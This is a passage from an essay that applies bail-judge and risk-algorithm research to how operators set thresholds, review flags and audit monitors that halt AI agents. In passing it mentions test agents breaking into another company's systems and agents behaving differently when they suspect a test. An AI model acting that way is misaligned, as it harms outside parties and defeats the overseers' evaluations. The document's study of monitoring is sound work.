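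*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) uses a similar model in which judges care only about their reputations. In this model, judges become more lenient if someone else takes part of the blame for a released defendant's crime, even if they learn nothing new about the defendant. A change in Kentucky's bail law made it possible to test this prediction.

### Kentucky's recommendations

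Court employees in Kentucky scored each defendant from 0 to 24 on a checklist of twelve questions. Being charged while another case was pending added seven points, for example, and a prior felony conviction added one. An employee then phoned a judge to describe the case, and could also report whether the defendant's risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). The judge set bail within a few minutes.

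On 8 June 2011, a new state law began recommending release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, but made no recommendation for those at high risk. The scoring stayed the same, and judges could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". If recommendations only convey information, this one should not have changed judges' decisions, because the risk levels were already available to them.

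Albright compared about 131,000 bail decisions from before and after the change. Low-risk and moderate-risk defendants became 15 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail, relative to high-risk defendants, whose cases the recommendation didn't cover. This was an increase of about 50% over the starting rate of 31%. The effect appeared at every score from 0 to 13, though Black defendants benefited less than white defendants with the same score.

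A second comparison used defendants close to the cut-off. Someone with 13 points is much like someone with 14, but only the person with 13 received the recommendation. Before the law, defendants just below the cut-off were already 6.1 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail, partly because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high". Afterwards the gap was 13.7 percentage points. Only 16% of defendants with 14 points were released without money bail, so the difference of 7.6 percentage points is again an increase of almost 50% relative to that rate.

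The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored until then, so part of the effect could come from the risk level itself. To estimate how much, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The label made a 6.7-point difference there before the law and an 8.3-point difference after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the labels in about 80% of cases. In a later version of the paper, Albright (2025) therefore treats 50% as the effect of the whole law and attributes an increase of 30–40% near the cut-off to the recommendation alone. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 points for people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, and judges could hardly have learned anything new about them from a label.

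Albright's explanation is that the legislature now shared the blame if a released defendant committed a crime. This fits the results, but the data don't include judges' reasons. Some judges may have accepted the legislature's view of how much risk was tolerable. Either way, a written recommendation changed many decisions without adding any information about the case.

### Judges facing election

A recommendation can also increase the blame for leniency, since a judge who releases someone after an algorithm has recommended detention is more exposed than one who had no recommendation. Albright cites Milwaukee's district attorney, who faced calls for removal after a person released on low bail killed six people. One of the critics' complaints was that the bail was inconsistent with the person's risk assessment.

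*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studies bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) changed little, though the extra detentions may have been too few to affect the overall rate. Still, the result does not support the idea that public scrutiny makes judges use an algorithm better.

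### Whether people improve on the algorithm

Even a judge with the right incentives may be bad at telling which recommendations to reject. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 37,855 decisions by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges saw the algorithm's risk scores, its recommendation, and facts it didn't use, such as a detailed description of the charges. They overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

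A judge may override an algorithm because she wants fewer people in jail, even if she agrees with it about who is risky. To set such preferences aside, the economists compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had chosen which 80% to release.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

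The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and the defendants in those cases looked similar on paper. They had similar experience and political affiliations but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They differed from the weaker judges in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses, which predict little.

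Unrelated cases also influenced the weaker judges. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows that their release rate fell by as much as 12 percentage points after they heard the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release. The better judges showed no such drop.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was less favourable to the algorithm. Court staff gave the judge a Public Safety Assessment report, with risk scores and a recommendation, only if the case number ended in an even digit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. With the report, the judge's decisions agreed with the recommendation about six percentage points more often, but they were no more accurate. Following every recommendation would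 have meant demanding cash bail from more people who wouldn't have been arrested again anyway. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts, was also harsher than the judge.

The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), again found modest changes in decisions. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% were released without having to pay when the tool's report was available, compared with 58% when it wasn't. But 28% of all defendants in the group with reports were accused of new crimes, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Missed court dates and days in jail didn't change significantly either. Danser and colleagues suspect that the tool was poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people in that county. They also estimate that the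 type of bail affected the behaviour of only about one arrested person in twenty, in which case better bail decisions could achieve little.

The Wisconsin result is compatible with the finding that most judges make poor overrides. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well judges and the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. The Wisconsin comparison also tested the tool's threshold, which was harsher than the judge's. An algorithm can rank cases better than a person and still make worse recommendations if its threshold is wrong.

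An operator can test its reviewers at a fixed halt rate in the same way. The invented company's reviewers halt about 17 of the 208 flagged sessions each day, and 7.2 of those are dangerous. If the 17 flags with the highest monitor scores included eight dangerous sessions, the company could halt those 17 automatically, which would stop more dangerous sessions and save 52 hours of reading a day. If they included only two, the reviewers would be much better than the monitor scores at picking out dangerous sessions.

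### People and monitors on the same commands

In 2026, Anthropic directly compared human testers with auto mode's monitor at judging dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in which an agent asked for permission before running commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Auto mode's monitor judged the same commands.

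| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89.0%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%, because the testers refused 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed.

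The share of dangerous commands that testers refused also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though testers who approved everything quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

Anthropic adds that users approve 97% of permission requests in ordinary use, and takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex. The approval rate is weak evidence of that, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, which is stronger evidence. People evidently push back when they have something substantial to judge, although many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger.

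Anthropic sells auto mode, and it published the study while announcing that auto mode would become the default for many customers. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose by approving a bad command. The comparison also gives no false-positive rate for auto mode or the testers. The gap is so wide that auto mode would probably still outperform people in a fairer test. But the 13.6% comes from people clicking through a stream of mostly harmless requests. A trained reviewer who spends 15 minutes on a session that a monitor has already flagged should do much better.

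The invented company needs its reviewers to do much better. Given its costs, pausing agents for review does more good than harm only if reviewers catch at least 73% of the dangerous sessions they read. The company would gain 96 units a day at a 90% catch rate and lose 128 at 50%.

These results favour letting the monitor decide on single commands and leaving people a few decisions that they have time to consider. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems that customers rely on). That advice is consistent with its study if such changes are rare, because someone who reviews two a day doesn't have to work through dozens of requests.

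### Which way an AI operator is likely to lean

Nobody appears to have measured how blame affects the people who halt AI agents. The bail research suggests that they will give too much weight to whichever error is easier to see. For an operator, that could be either halting an agent unnecessarily or failing to halt one that should have been stopped.

In ordinary times, the wrongful halt is probably the more visible error for an operator. The task stops, and the user complains the same day. A rightful halt leaves only a log entry for a command that never ran, so the reviewer gets no thanks, even for saving a database. A judge is in the reverse position. Much of the harm from a missed danger may also fall on customers or strangers instead of the operator, as it did when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

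After a publicised incident, missed danger is the error everyone notices. Managers may then demand a halt on every flag, much as the weaker judges jailed more people after hearing about someone else's violent crime. Reviewers who clear a flagged agent also take a personal risk, because the log will record that they dismissed a warning. Albright quotes a school therapist with the same worry about ignoring an algorithm's warning: "you're just going to let them go?"

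The next table applies the private threshold to the invented company, where deleting live data does 100 units of harm and a flag has a 3.8% chance of being correct. In every row, the company bears all the harm from a halt.

| Situation | Harm the company feels from a deletion | Pause above | Shut down above | Response to an average flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It feels all of the harm | 100 | 1.1% | 21% | Pause |
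| Most of the harm falls on outsiders | 20 | 5.6% | Never | Continue |
| A similar incident has just made the news | 1,000 | 0.11% | 2.1% | Pause, then shut down if nobody learns more |

A news story could move the company from the second row to the third in a day, without any change in its agents or monitor. People within the company may also be in different rows. A product manager whose bonus depends on completed tasks will tend towards the second, and a reviewer who must sign off on each cleared agent will tend towards the third.

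### A published rule

The simplest remedy is to write down the threshold for each kind of harm and promise that nobody will be penalized for following it. Kentucky's experience suggests that such a rule would change decisions. Albright describes similar evidence from immigration detention in the United States, where releases fell by half after the authorities removed recommendations to release people, although the risk predictions changed at the same time.

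Rules can also make it less important who decides. The Inquest essay describes a study of nearly 70,000 arraignments in New York City. Judges who had been prosecutors or police officers were about 4% more likely to order detention than judges with no background in law enforcement or legal services, and they set bail about 32% higher. The difference in detention largely disappeared for most lower-level charges, where a 2020 reform made release mandatory. It was largest for violent felonies, where judges kept full discretion.

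But the effect of a recommendation may fade. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) found that a risk assessment policy in a large Texas county reduced pretrial detention by 8.5%, but for no more than two months. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the wider research and concludes that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges. It also cites a sentencing study in which the influence of an algorithm's recommendations declined over time. An operator should therefore keep checking how often its reviewers follow the rule.

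A rule that people follow can also do harm if its threshold is wrong. Kentucky's cut-off for lenient bail was 14 points, which covered 90% of cases when judges were granting lenient bail in only 32%. A cut-off of about 4 points would have matched the judges' existing practice. The legislature chose the higher number because it wanted fewer people in jail, and a different legislature could have used the same scores to recommend more detention.

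### Separating the threshold from the product team

A company could let people who aren't responsible for the product's sales or speed set the threshold. None of these bail studies tests this directly. Kentucky comes closest, because the legislature set the cut-off while the judges who applied it faced the blame. But the legislature had its own interest in reducing the cost of the state's jails.

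A separate safety team would also have its own interests. If the company judged the team only by the number of incidents, the team would have an incentive to set the threshold too low, and the extra halts would burden other people. Separation is likely to help only if the company holds the team responsible for wrongful halts as well as missed dangers.

### Recording both errors

To do that, the company has to record both errors in the same unit. In the invented figures, pauses and mistaken shutdowns of safe agents do 400 units of harm a day. Missed dangers do 280, of which 200 come from the two dangerous sessions the monitor doesn't flag and 80 from those reviewers wrongly clear. A company that recorded only incidents would see the 280 and be tempted to halt more agents, while one that recorded only user complaints would see the 400 and be tempted to halt fewer.

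The judges' elections show the risk of relying on scrutiny alone. Voters hear about crimes by released defendants but seldom about needless detentions, so closer attention from voters can make judges harsher without making them more accurate. Incident reviews that examine only missed dangers could likewise lead an operator's staff to halt more agents without judging them more accurately.

Users report only the halts that bother them, and they may not know whether the agent was safe. To record halts and incidents equally well, the company would have to investigate a sample of halts as thoroughly as it investigates incidents.

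### Limiting who may override

Since one judge in ten improved on the algorithm, an operator might allow overrides only by people with a similar record. This limit shouldn't apply to every flag, because reviewers have to clear most of them. It makes more sense for departures from the written rule, such as resuming an agent after a colleague has ruled against its session.

Finding the right people to decide is difficult. Angelova and colleagues estimated that about a tenth of judges beat the algorithm, but even with about 600 cases per judge, their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show reliably which ones.

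The company would have similar trouble. A reviewer who reads 32 flagged sessions a day sees about 1.2 dangerous ones. Distinguishing a reviewer who catches 90% of them from one who catches 80% takes more than 100 dangerous sessions, or about five months of work, and someone else has to determine which sessions were dangerous.

The company could speed this up by planting sessions it already knows to be dangerous, as Anthropic did with single commands. At five a day, the same test would take about a month. The company would also have to plant safe sessions, because otherwise a reviewer who judged every session dangerous would get a perfect score. The planted sessions would have to resemble real ones closely, or reviewers could score well by recognising the plants.

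## Checking the threshold when halted agents show no outcome

In the invented example, 200 of the company's 208 daily flags are false alarms, but a real operator wouldn't know that. A halted agent does no damage whether it was dangerous or safe, so the operator would see 208 paused agents and no deleted data, and every wrongful halt would look like a success.

Court records have the same gap. Courts learn whether released defendants come back for trial, but a jailed defendant has no chance to miss a court date or commit a crime outside. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because outcomes (the "labels") exist only for the people a judge selected for release. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that this makes it harder to improve on current practice, because all the evidence comes from decisions made under it.

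Researchers can assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants who resemble them, but this can fail in two ways. If judges jail everyone of a certain kind, there is nobody similar to compare them with. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often don't work even when the records contain everything the judge knew. And if the judge saw something that the records leave out, defendants who look similar in the records may actually differ. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), the data then support only a range of answers unless the researcher makes further assumptions.

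### How New York's judges ranked defendants

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) worked around both obstacles with records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict whether a defendant would miss court, based on age, current charge and criminal record. New York law required judges to consider only that risk, so "crime" in the study's New York results mostly means a missed court date. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed court.

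The judges and the algorithm disagreed most about the riskiest defendants. Judges released 48.5% of those the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%. Of those they released, 56.3% missed a court date, and police rearrested 62.7%.

The judges might have made these releases knowingly, because they thought jail too harmful to impose even on someone with a 56% chance of missing court. To find out whether the judges had a high threshold or ranked defendants' risk badly, Kleinberg and colleagues compared strict judges with lenient ones. As in Philadelphia and Miami, which judge hears a case is close to random, because it depends largely on who is working that day.

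The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the second group had ranked defendants as the algorithm did and only set a lower threshold for jail, all its extra detainees would have come from the riskiest 12%, but only a third did. The rest came from across the remaining risk range, including people the algorithm rated as very safe.

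Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, the stricter judges as a group jailed an extra 13.0% of defendants and reduced crime by 18.7%. Jailing people in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction with an extra 6.3% jailed, or a 32.9% reduction with the same extra 13.0%. The additional people to jail are chosen only from defendants whom lenient judges released. Their outcomes are on record, so the comparison requires no guesses about what people in jail would have done if released.

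Replacing the judges' ranking altogether would also mean releasing some people the judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues had no outcomes for this group, so they assumed that jailed defendants would have missed court as often as released defendants with similar records. In their simulation, the algorithm cut crime by 24.7% with the same share of people in jail, or jailed 41.8% fewer people with the same amount of crime. Both figures assume that judges would follow the algorithm every time.

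### How far to trust the imputed outcomes

The imputation would be wrong if judges made good use of information missing from the records. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of gang tattoos. If judges see the tattoos and jail every young defendant who has one, the young defendants they release are safer than those they jail, and the imputation makes the jailed ones look safer than they are.

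The economists checked for this in several ways:

- They used outcomes from the most lenient judges' cases to predict crime among people whom stricter judges released. If the lenient judges had been unusually good at spotting hidden danger, the predictions would have been too low. They were about right at every level of risk.
- They looked at individual judges whose release rates varied from one court session to another. Skilled use of hidden information should have made a judge's released defendants safer than predicted in the more lenient sessions, but they weren't.
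- They split the simulated gain into its parts and found that most of it came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released. That part needs no imputed outcomes.

We learn little from these checks about people whom even the most lenient judges jail. The economists therefore tried the worst possible assumption about these people, that all of them would have missed court. The algorithm still kept 58% of its reduction in crime or 44% of its reduction in jailing, which is about 14% less crime or 18% fewer people in jail. So the size of the gain depends on what is assumed about this group, but there is a gain even in the worst case.

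The gains were smaller, at 18.8% and 24.5%, in a national dataset of 151,461 felony defendants, where the outcome included rearrests as well as missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to imitate the New York judges, and it outperformed them. This suggests that much of what swayed judges in individual cases was noise, which fits the later finding that most judges' overrides made outcomes worse.

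### A wrong threshold or a bad ranking

An operator that halts too many safe agents could have a wrong threshold or a monitor that ranks agents poorly by risk. Moving the threshold corrects the first problem, but if the ranking is poor, it mostly trades halting safe agents for letting unsafe ones run.

Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, sorted 510 alarms from agent monitors by the monitor's own score and found true and false alarms mixed throughout, so no cut-off would have separated them. The alarms came from four combinations of monitor and test set, and between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms in each concerned safe sessions. These were benchmarks, so the shares are weak evidence of precision in ordinary work.

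They also describe a problem with training a better monitor. The safe sessions an operator can easily collect are those the old monitor let through. False alarms are safe sessions it stopped, so they probably look different. A new monitor that learns what "safe" means from the sessions that were let through may repeat the old one's mistakes.

### Assigning strictness at random

An operator can deliberately create the kind of comparison that New York's court schedule created by accident. Suppose the invented company runs a random tenth of its sessions at the monitor's strict setting and the rest at the current one. Across all sessions, the strict setting would raise 152 fewer flags a day than the current one, so in the random tenth, about 15 agents a day keep working when the current setting would have paused them. The company can then see what those agents do. If 1.3% of them are dangerous,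 as the earlier figures imply, one will do harm about every five days.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops the general method of using differences between decision-makers to recover missing outcomes. The method also works for human reviewers. If the company assigns flagged sessions to reviewers at random, it can check whether the stricter reviewers' extra halts are the riskiest of the sessions that lenient reviewers would clear, or come from across the range of risk, as the New York judges' extra detainees did.

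Court records may omit something that influenced the judge, such as a defendant's tattoo. Operators can avoid this problem with a monitor by storing everything it received. A reviewer's decision is harder to reconstruct, because the reviewer may have asked a colleague about the task and not written down the answer.

The weakness is that sessions which every setting or reviewer halts still have no outcomes.

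### Releasing some flagged agents at random

The payments company Stripe had this problem with its fraud model. The model blocked suspicious payments, so nobody could tell which of them were legitimate. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat, a manager at Stripe, explains the solution, which is to randomly let through a few of the payments the model would have blocked.

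His made-up example has a million payments, of which the model would block 100,000. Stripe lets through 5% of those, or 5,000, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. The model's precision is therefore about 80%. Each released payment represents 20 similar ones, so the 100,000 probably include 80,000 frauds. The model also allowed 10,000 frauds, so it caught about 80,000 of 90,000, a recall of 89%.

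Stripe releases more of the blocked payments near the cut-off, where the model's predictions are least certain, and almost none at the highest scores. Releasing all of them with the same probability would waste money on obvious fraud. Stripe then weights each released payment by one divided by its chance of release, so a payment with a one in five chance counts as five. Manapat suggests setting a budget for the losses, such as $10,000 of fraud a month.

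An operator could release borderline agents in the same way, under a restriction that limits the damage but still lets the operator see whether the agent would have caused it. The invented company could let a released agent work as normal but hold any command that would delete live data until a person has checked it. An attempt to delete data that the user didn't ask it to touch would count as harm, even though no data was lost. Taking away the agent's permission to delete would be a poor choice for this purpose because it would lose 4 units of work per session. Over 300 releases, that comes to 1,200 units, while the four or so deletions expected among them would do only about 400 units of harm.

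### How many releases are enough

Suppose the company releases 300 agents from just above its cut-off and none attempts a harmful deletion. The true rate of attempts could still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of seeing no attempts in 300 releases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Higher rates would make that result even less likely, so statisticians would call 1% the 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of releases gives a quick approximation of this bound.

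That bound is just below the 1.1% threshold at which pausing becomes worthwhile, so the company could stop pausing agents with such scores. One harmful attempt would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and the company would need more releases before it could stop.

| Rate the company wants to rule out | Releases needed with no harm | Releases needed with one harm |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% (pausing for review) | 95 | 150 |
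| 1.1% (pausing alone) | 270 | 425 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,740 |

The first row matters because pausing an agent for review also leads to some mistaken shutdowns, and accounting for them raised the company's threshold to 3.1%. Ruling out that rate takes about a third as many releases.

A harmful attempt by a released agent doesn't prove the company was right to pause these agents. Only one of the 301 flags that the loose setting adds is correct, yet 300 random releases from that group would have a 63% chance of including at least one dangerous agent. The company should expect to need more than 300 releases to check its threshold, even when that threshold is too low.

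It should also fix the number of releases in advance. Suppose it plans to stop after 270 harmless releases but, if one agent does harm, continues to 425 and still clears the group if no other agent does. Either check alone would wrongly clear a group with a 1.1% harm rate about 5% of the time, but using both would do so about 7.6% of the time, and further extensions would raise that figure.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) deals with a similar difficulty. A developer testing an agent before deployment wants to know how likely the next session is to contain a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet, and will keep looking at the results along the way. The paper's method gives an upper bound on that probability, which stays valid however often the developer checks it. The invented company would need a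 bound of that kind to check its releases day by day.

### When a random release is too dangerous

If the true rate equals the rate the company hopes to rule out, a trial of this size has a 95% chance of producing at least one harm, because of how the sample size is calculated. The company should therefore run the trial only if it could tolerate that harm.

A company that tests its threshold by letting some flagged agents continue could accept the deletion of a table it has just backed up. It could not accept a break-in at another company, whose owners never agreed to take part, the publication of secrets, which can't be recalled, or any other action that a monitor should never approve. Restricting what the agents can do makes a trial acceptable only if the restriction reliably stops the harm in question. For example, holding delete commands does not prevent a leak.

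The check also becomes impractical for very severe harms. If the harm is ten times as bad, the threshold for a pause falls to about 0.1%, and the company would need around 3,000 harmless releases.

### Continuing a halted session in a sandbox

When a session is too dangerous to release, the operator can save the agent's state at the halt and let a copy continue in a sandbox, which has no equivalent for a defendant.

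Saving and restoring an agent's state is becoming easier. In *Planarian*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that saves an agent's files and running programs and can then return to an earlier state or start several separate branches from it. Saving and restoring added 1–3% to the time agents took on system and database tasks. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a sandbox that saves an agent's state while the agent waits for the language model's next response, so saving causes almost no delay.

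One continuation isn't enough, because the same agent can act differently from the same starting point. *RippleCP* (2026), which restored coding agents from saved states, had to repeat comparisons whose results were unstable. If a copy deletes live data in three runs out of ten, the operator can roughly estimate a 30% chance of deletion for that session. But ten runs each of 30 sessions provide less evidence than 300 releases, since all ten runs of a session share the same task and history.

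The larger difficulty is making the sandbox resemble the real environment. A copied agent may need to query a customer database or send a message to a colleague, and the operator can't let it do so for real. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes tests of customer-service agents in which such tools returned made-up but plausible answers. Those tests caught faulty tool calls but did not cover side effects or lasting changes to data. Guo and colleagues point out that restoring an agent's local files doesn't undo what it did elsewhere, so a restored report may not match the database it describes. Their system records an undo action for each remote change, which works only for changes that can be undone.

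OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much realism affects predictions of misbehaviour. The researchers gave a new model the opening parts of real ChatGPT conversations, had it write the next reply and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the model's release, they compared these predictions with real conversations. Most predictions for three models were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst one for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, with 1.7 cases predicted per 100,000 replies and 35.2 observed. Differences between the simulated and real environments caused most of the large errors. Without them, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

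A 21-fold error could easily change the company's decision from continuing to shutting down. These were also mostly single replies in a chat, and a continued agent session depends much more on its tools. A harmful act in the sandbox is therefore stronger evidence than a harmless run, especially since some agents behave differently when they suspect a test. An operator could check its sandbox by continuing borderline sessions there and also letting them continue for real. If the rates of harm are similar, it can put more trust in the sandbox results for more dangerous sessions.

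### Reading sessions that nobody flagged

Random releases don't reveal which dangerous sessions the monitor missed, so someone still has to read unflagged sessions. Those ran to the end, so a reviewer can check what happened, but a random sample of 300 would have only a 6% chance of including a dangerous one.

Stripe's weighting makes the search quicker. The 301 sessions just below the invented company's current cut-off contain one of the day's two missed dangers, so the company should read many of those and a smaller share of the rest, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. It can't skip the low-scoring sessions, because the other missed danger is among them.

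A second AI model could do some of the reading. Li and colleagues extend their method so that a cheap, imperfect AI labeller can replace part of the human labelling, and their bounds remain valid. Some human labels are still needed to estimate how often the AI labeller is wrong.

### Old data about new models

Even a well-measured rate goes out of date. In *Danger Ahead*, Koepke and Robinson call the forecasts of many bail tools "zombie predictions". The tools are based on data from defendants released years earlier, often in other places and without the text reminders of court dates or the drug counselling that many courts now offer. If these measures work, today's defendants are less risky than the tools predict, and judges who trust the predictions will jail people needlessly. The reform then looks less successful than it could have been.

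Koepke and Robinson had only early evidence that this was happening. They advise using recent local data, continuously comparing predictions with outcomes, and updating the tool.

Old data about agents can overstate or understate the risk, because a new model may be safer or more dangerous than the last one. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 11 of the 20 misbehaviour rates that Williams and colleagues tracked changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Rates also varied a lot while the same model was in use, though changes to its instructions may partly explain this.

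Suppose a new model cuts the invented company's base rate from ten dangerous sessions a day to five. The chance that a flag is correct falls from 3.8% to 2%, which is too low to justify pausing agents for review. Unless the company measures again, it will keep reviewing about 200 false alarms a day. Its trial of 300 releases measured only the old model, and repeating it at 15 releases a day would take 20 days. A company that changes models every month would therefore spend most of its time using a threshold it hasn't checked.

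Retraining the monitor can also cause problems. Manapat describes a fraud model that did much worse than its predecessor, although Stripe had built it the same way, using a year of newer data. The old model had been blocking fraud all that year, so much of the fraud was missing from the payments used to train the new one.

### One reform, two readings

People can disagree about a threshold even when they have the outcomes, as they did in Cook County, which includes Chicago. In September 2017, the county's chief judge ordered changes to bail that led to more releases. His office's May 2019 review found that the share of defendants released had risen from 71.6% to 80.5%, with "considerable stability" in the share of released defendants who stayed out of trouble. It concluded that the reform had not increased crime.

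Cassell and Fowles drew the opposite conclusion from the same study in *Does Bail Reform Increase Crime?*. If the share of released defendants who commit crimes stays the same while more are released, the number of crimes rises. They estimated that the number of released defendants charged with new crimes rose by 45% after the reform, and the number charged with new violent crimes rose by 33%.

The point about rates and counts is plainly right, but it explains an increase of only about 12%, the amount the release rate rose. The rest of the 45% depends on how Cassell and Fowles re-estimated the study's figures, which is more open to argument. They also reject the study's use of Chicago's total crime figures as evidence, since many things besides bail affect those.

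Whether the reform was a mistake depends on both any added crime by released defendants and the gain to the thousands of people whom judges would previously have jailed. Cassell and Fowles doubt that the benefits were large enough, but say they can't provide a full cost-benefit analysis.

The invented company could have the same argument about moving its monitor from the current setting to the strict one, which raises fewer flags. The monitor would miss four dangerous sessions a day instead of two, which a critic could fairly call alarming. But a manager could fairly call the results stable, since the share of unflagged sessions that do no harm would only fall from 99.98% to 99.96%. Neither figure includes the 150 safe agents a day that would no longer have to stop. The strict setting is the better choice when those agents and the reviewers' mistakes are included.

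## Checking whether errors fall unevenly on users and kinds of work

A threshold that does the most good overall can still put most of the wrongful halts on a few users. Security testers are likely to be among them, because their ordinary work includes scanning networks and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), which looks like an attack. An operator should break its errors down by user and by kind of work.

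Suppose a monitor gives every session a score of either 0.5% or 5%. The scores are calibrated for both web development and security testing, so 5% of the sessions scored 5% are dangerous in each group. The company pauses any agent that scores above 1.1%, the point above which a pause prevents more harm than it causes.

| Per 1,000 sessions | Web development | Security testing |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 5%, paused | 50 | 400 |
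| Scored 0.5%, left running | 950 | 600 |
| Dangerous sessions | 7.25 | 23 |
| Precision | 5% | 5% |
| Recall | 34.5% | 87.0% |
| False-positive rate | 4.8% | 38.9% |

A pause is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but the company halts 38.9% of the safe security sessions and only 4.8% of the safe web sessions. It is fair for the testers to complain that the company halts their safe sessions about eight times as often, and for the company to reply that it treats sessions with the same chance of harm in the same way.

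### Why both sides can be right

Much the same argument arose over COMPAS in 2016. The news organisation ProPublica examined defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups.

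Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how both findings could be true. The definitions of the error rates imply that

false-positive rate = base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × recall

If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, they can't also have the same recall and the same false-positive rate. In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. In the invented example, the odds of danger are 3.2 times as high for security sessions and recall is 2.5 times as high, so the false-positive rate is eight times as high. If recall were equal, the false-positive rate would still be 3.2 times as high.

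Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without any threshold. They asked for calibration in each group, the same average score for safe members of both groups, and the same average score for dangerous members. The reason these conditions conflict takes only a little algebra. Let p be a group's base rate, s the average score of its safe members and d the average score of its dangerous members. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to p, so

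p × d + (1 − p) × s = p, which gives (1 − p) × s = p × (1 − d)

If s and d are the same in both groups, this can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, with s equal to 0 and d equal to 1. Nearly meeting all three conditions likewise requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result applies to scores from people as well as from algorithms. A better training method can't remove the conflict unless it makes the monitor almost infallible.

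### The case for one threshold

If every halt does the same harm and every danger is equally bad, a single threshold prevents the most harm for a given number of halts. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved this for bail and showed that equalising false-positive rates generally requires a different threshold for each group. Two defendants with the same risk could then be treated differently because of their race.

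Researchers applied their own risk model to 3,377 Broward County defendants and set it to detain 30% of them. Among defendants who had no arrest for a violent crime over the next two years, the model detained 14% of those who were white and 32% of those who were Black when it used one threshold for everyone. Equalising those rates while detaining the same number of people would have raised violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%. About 14% of the people detained would then have been lower-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released.

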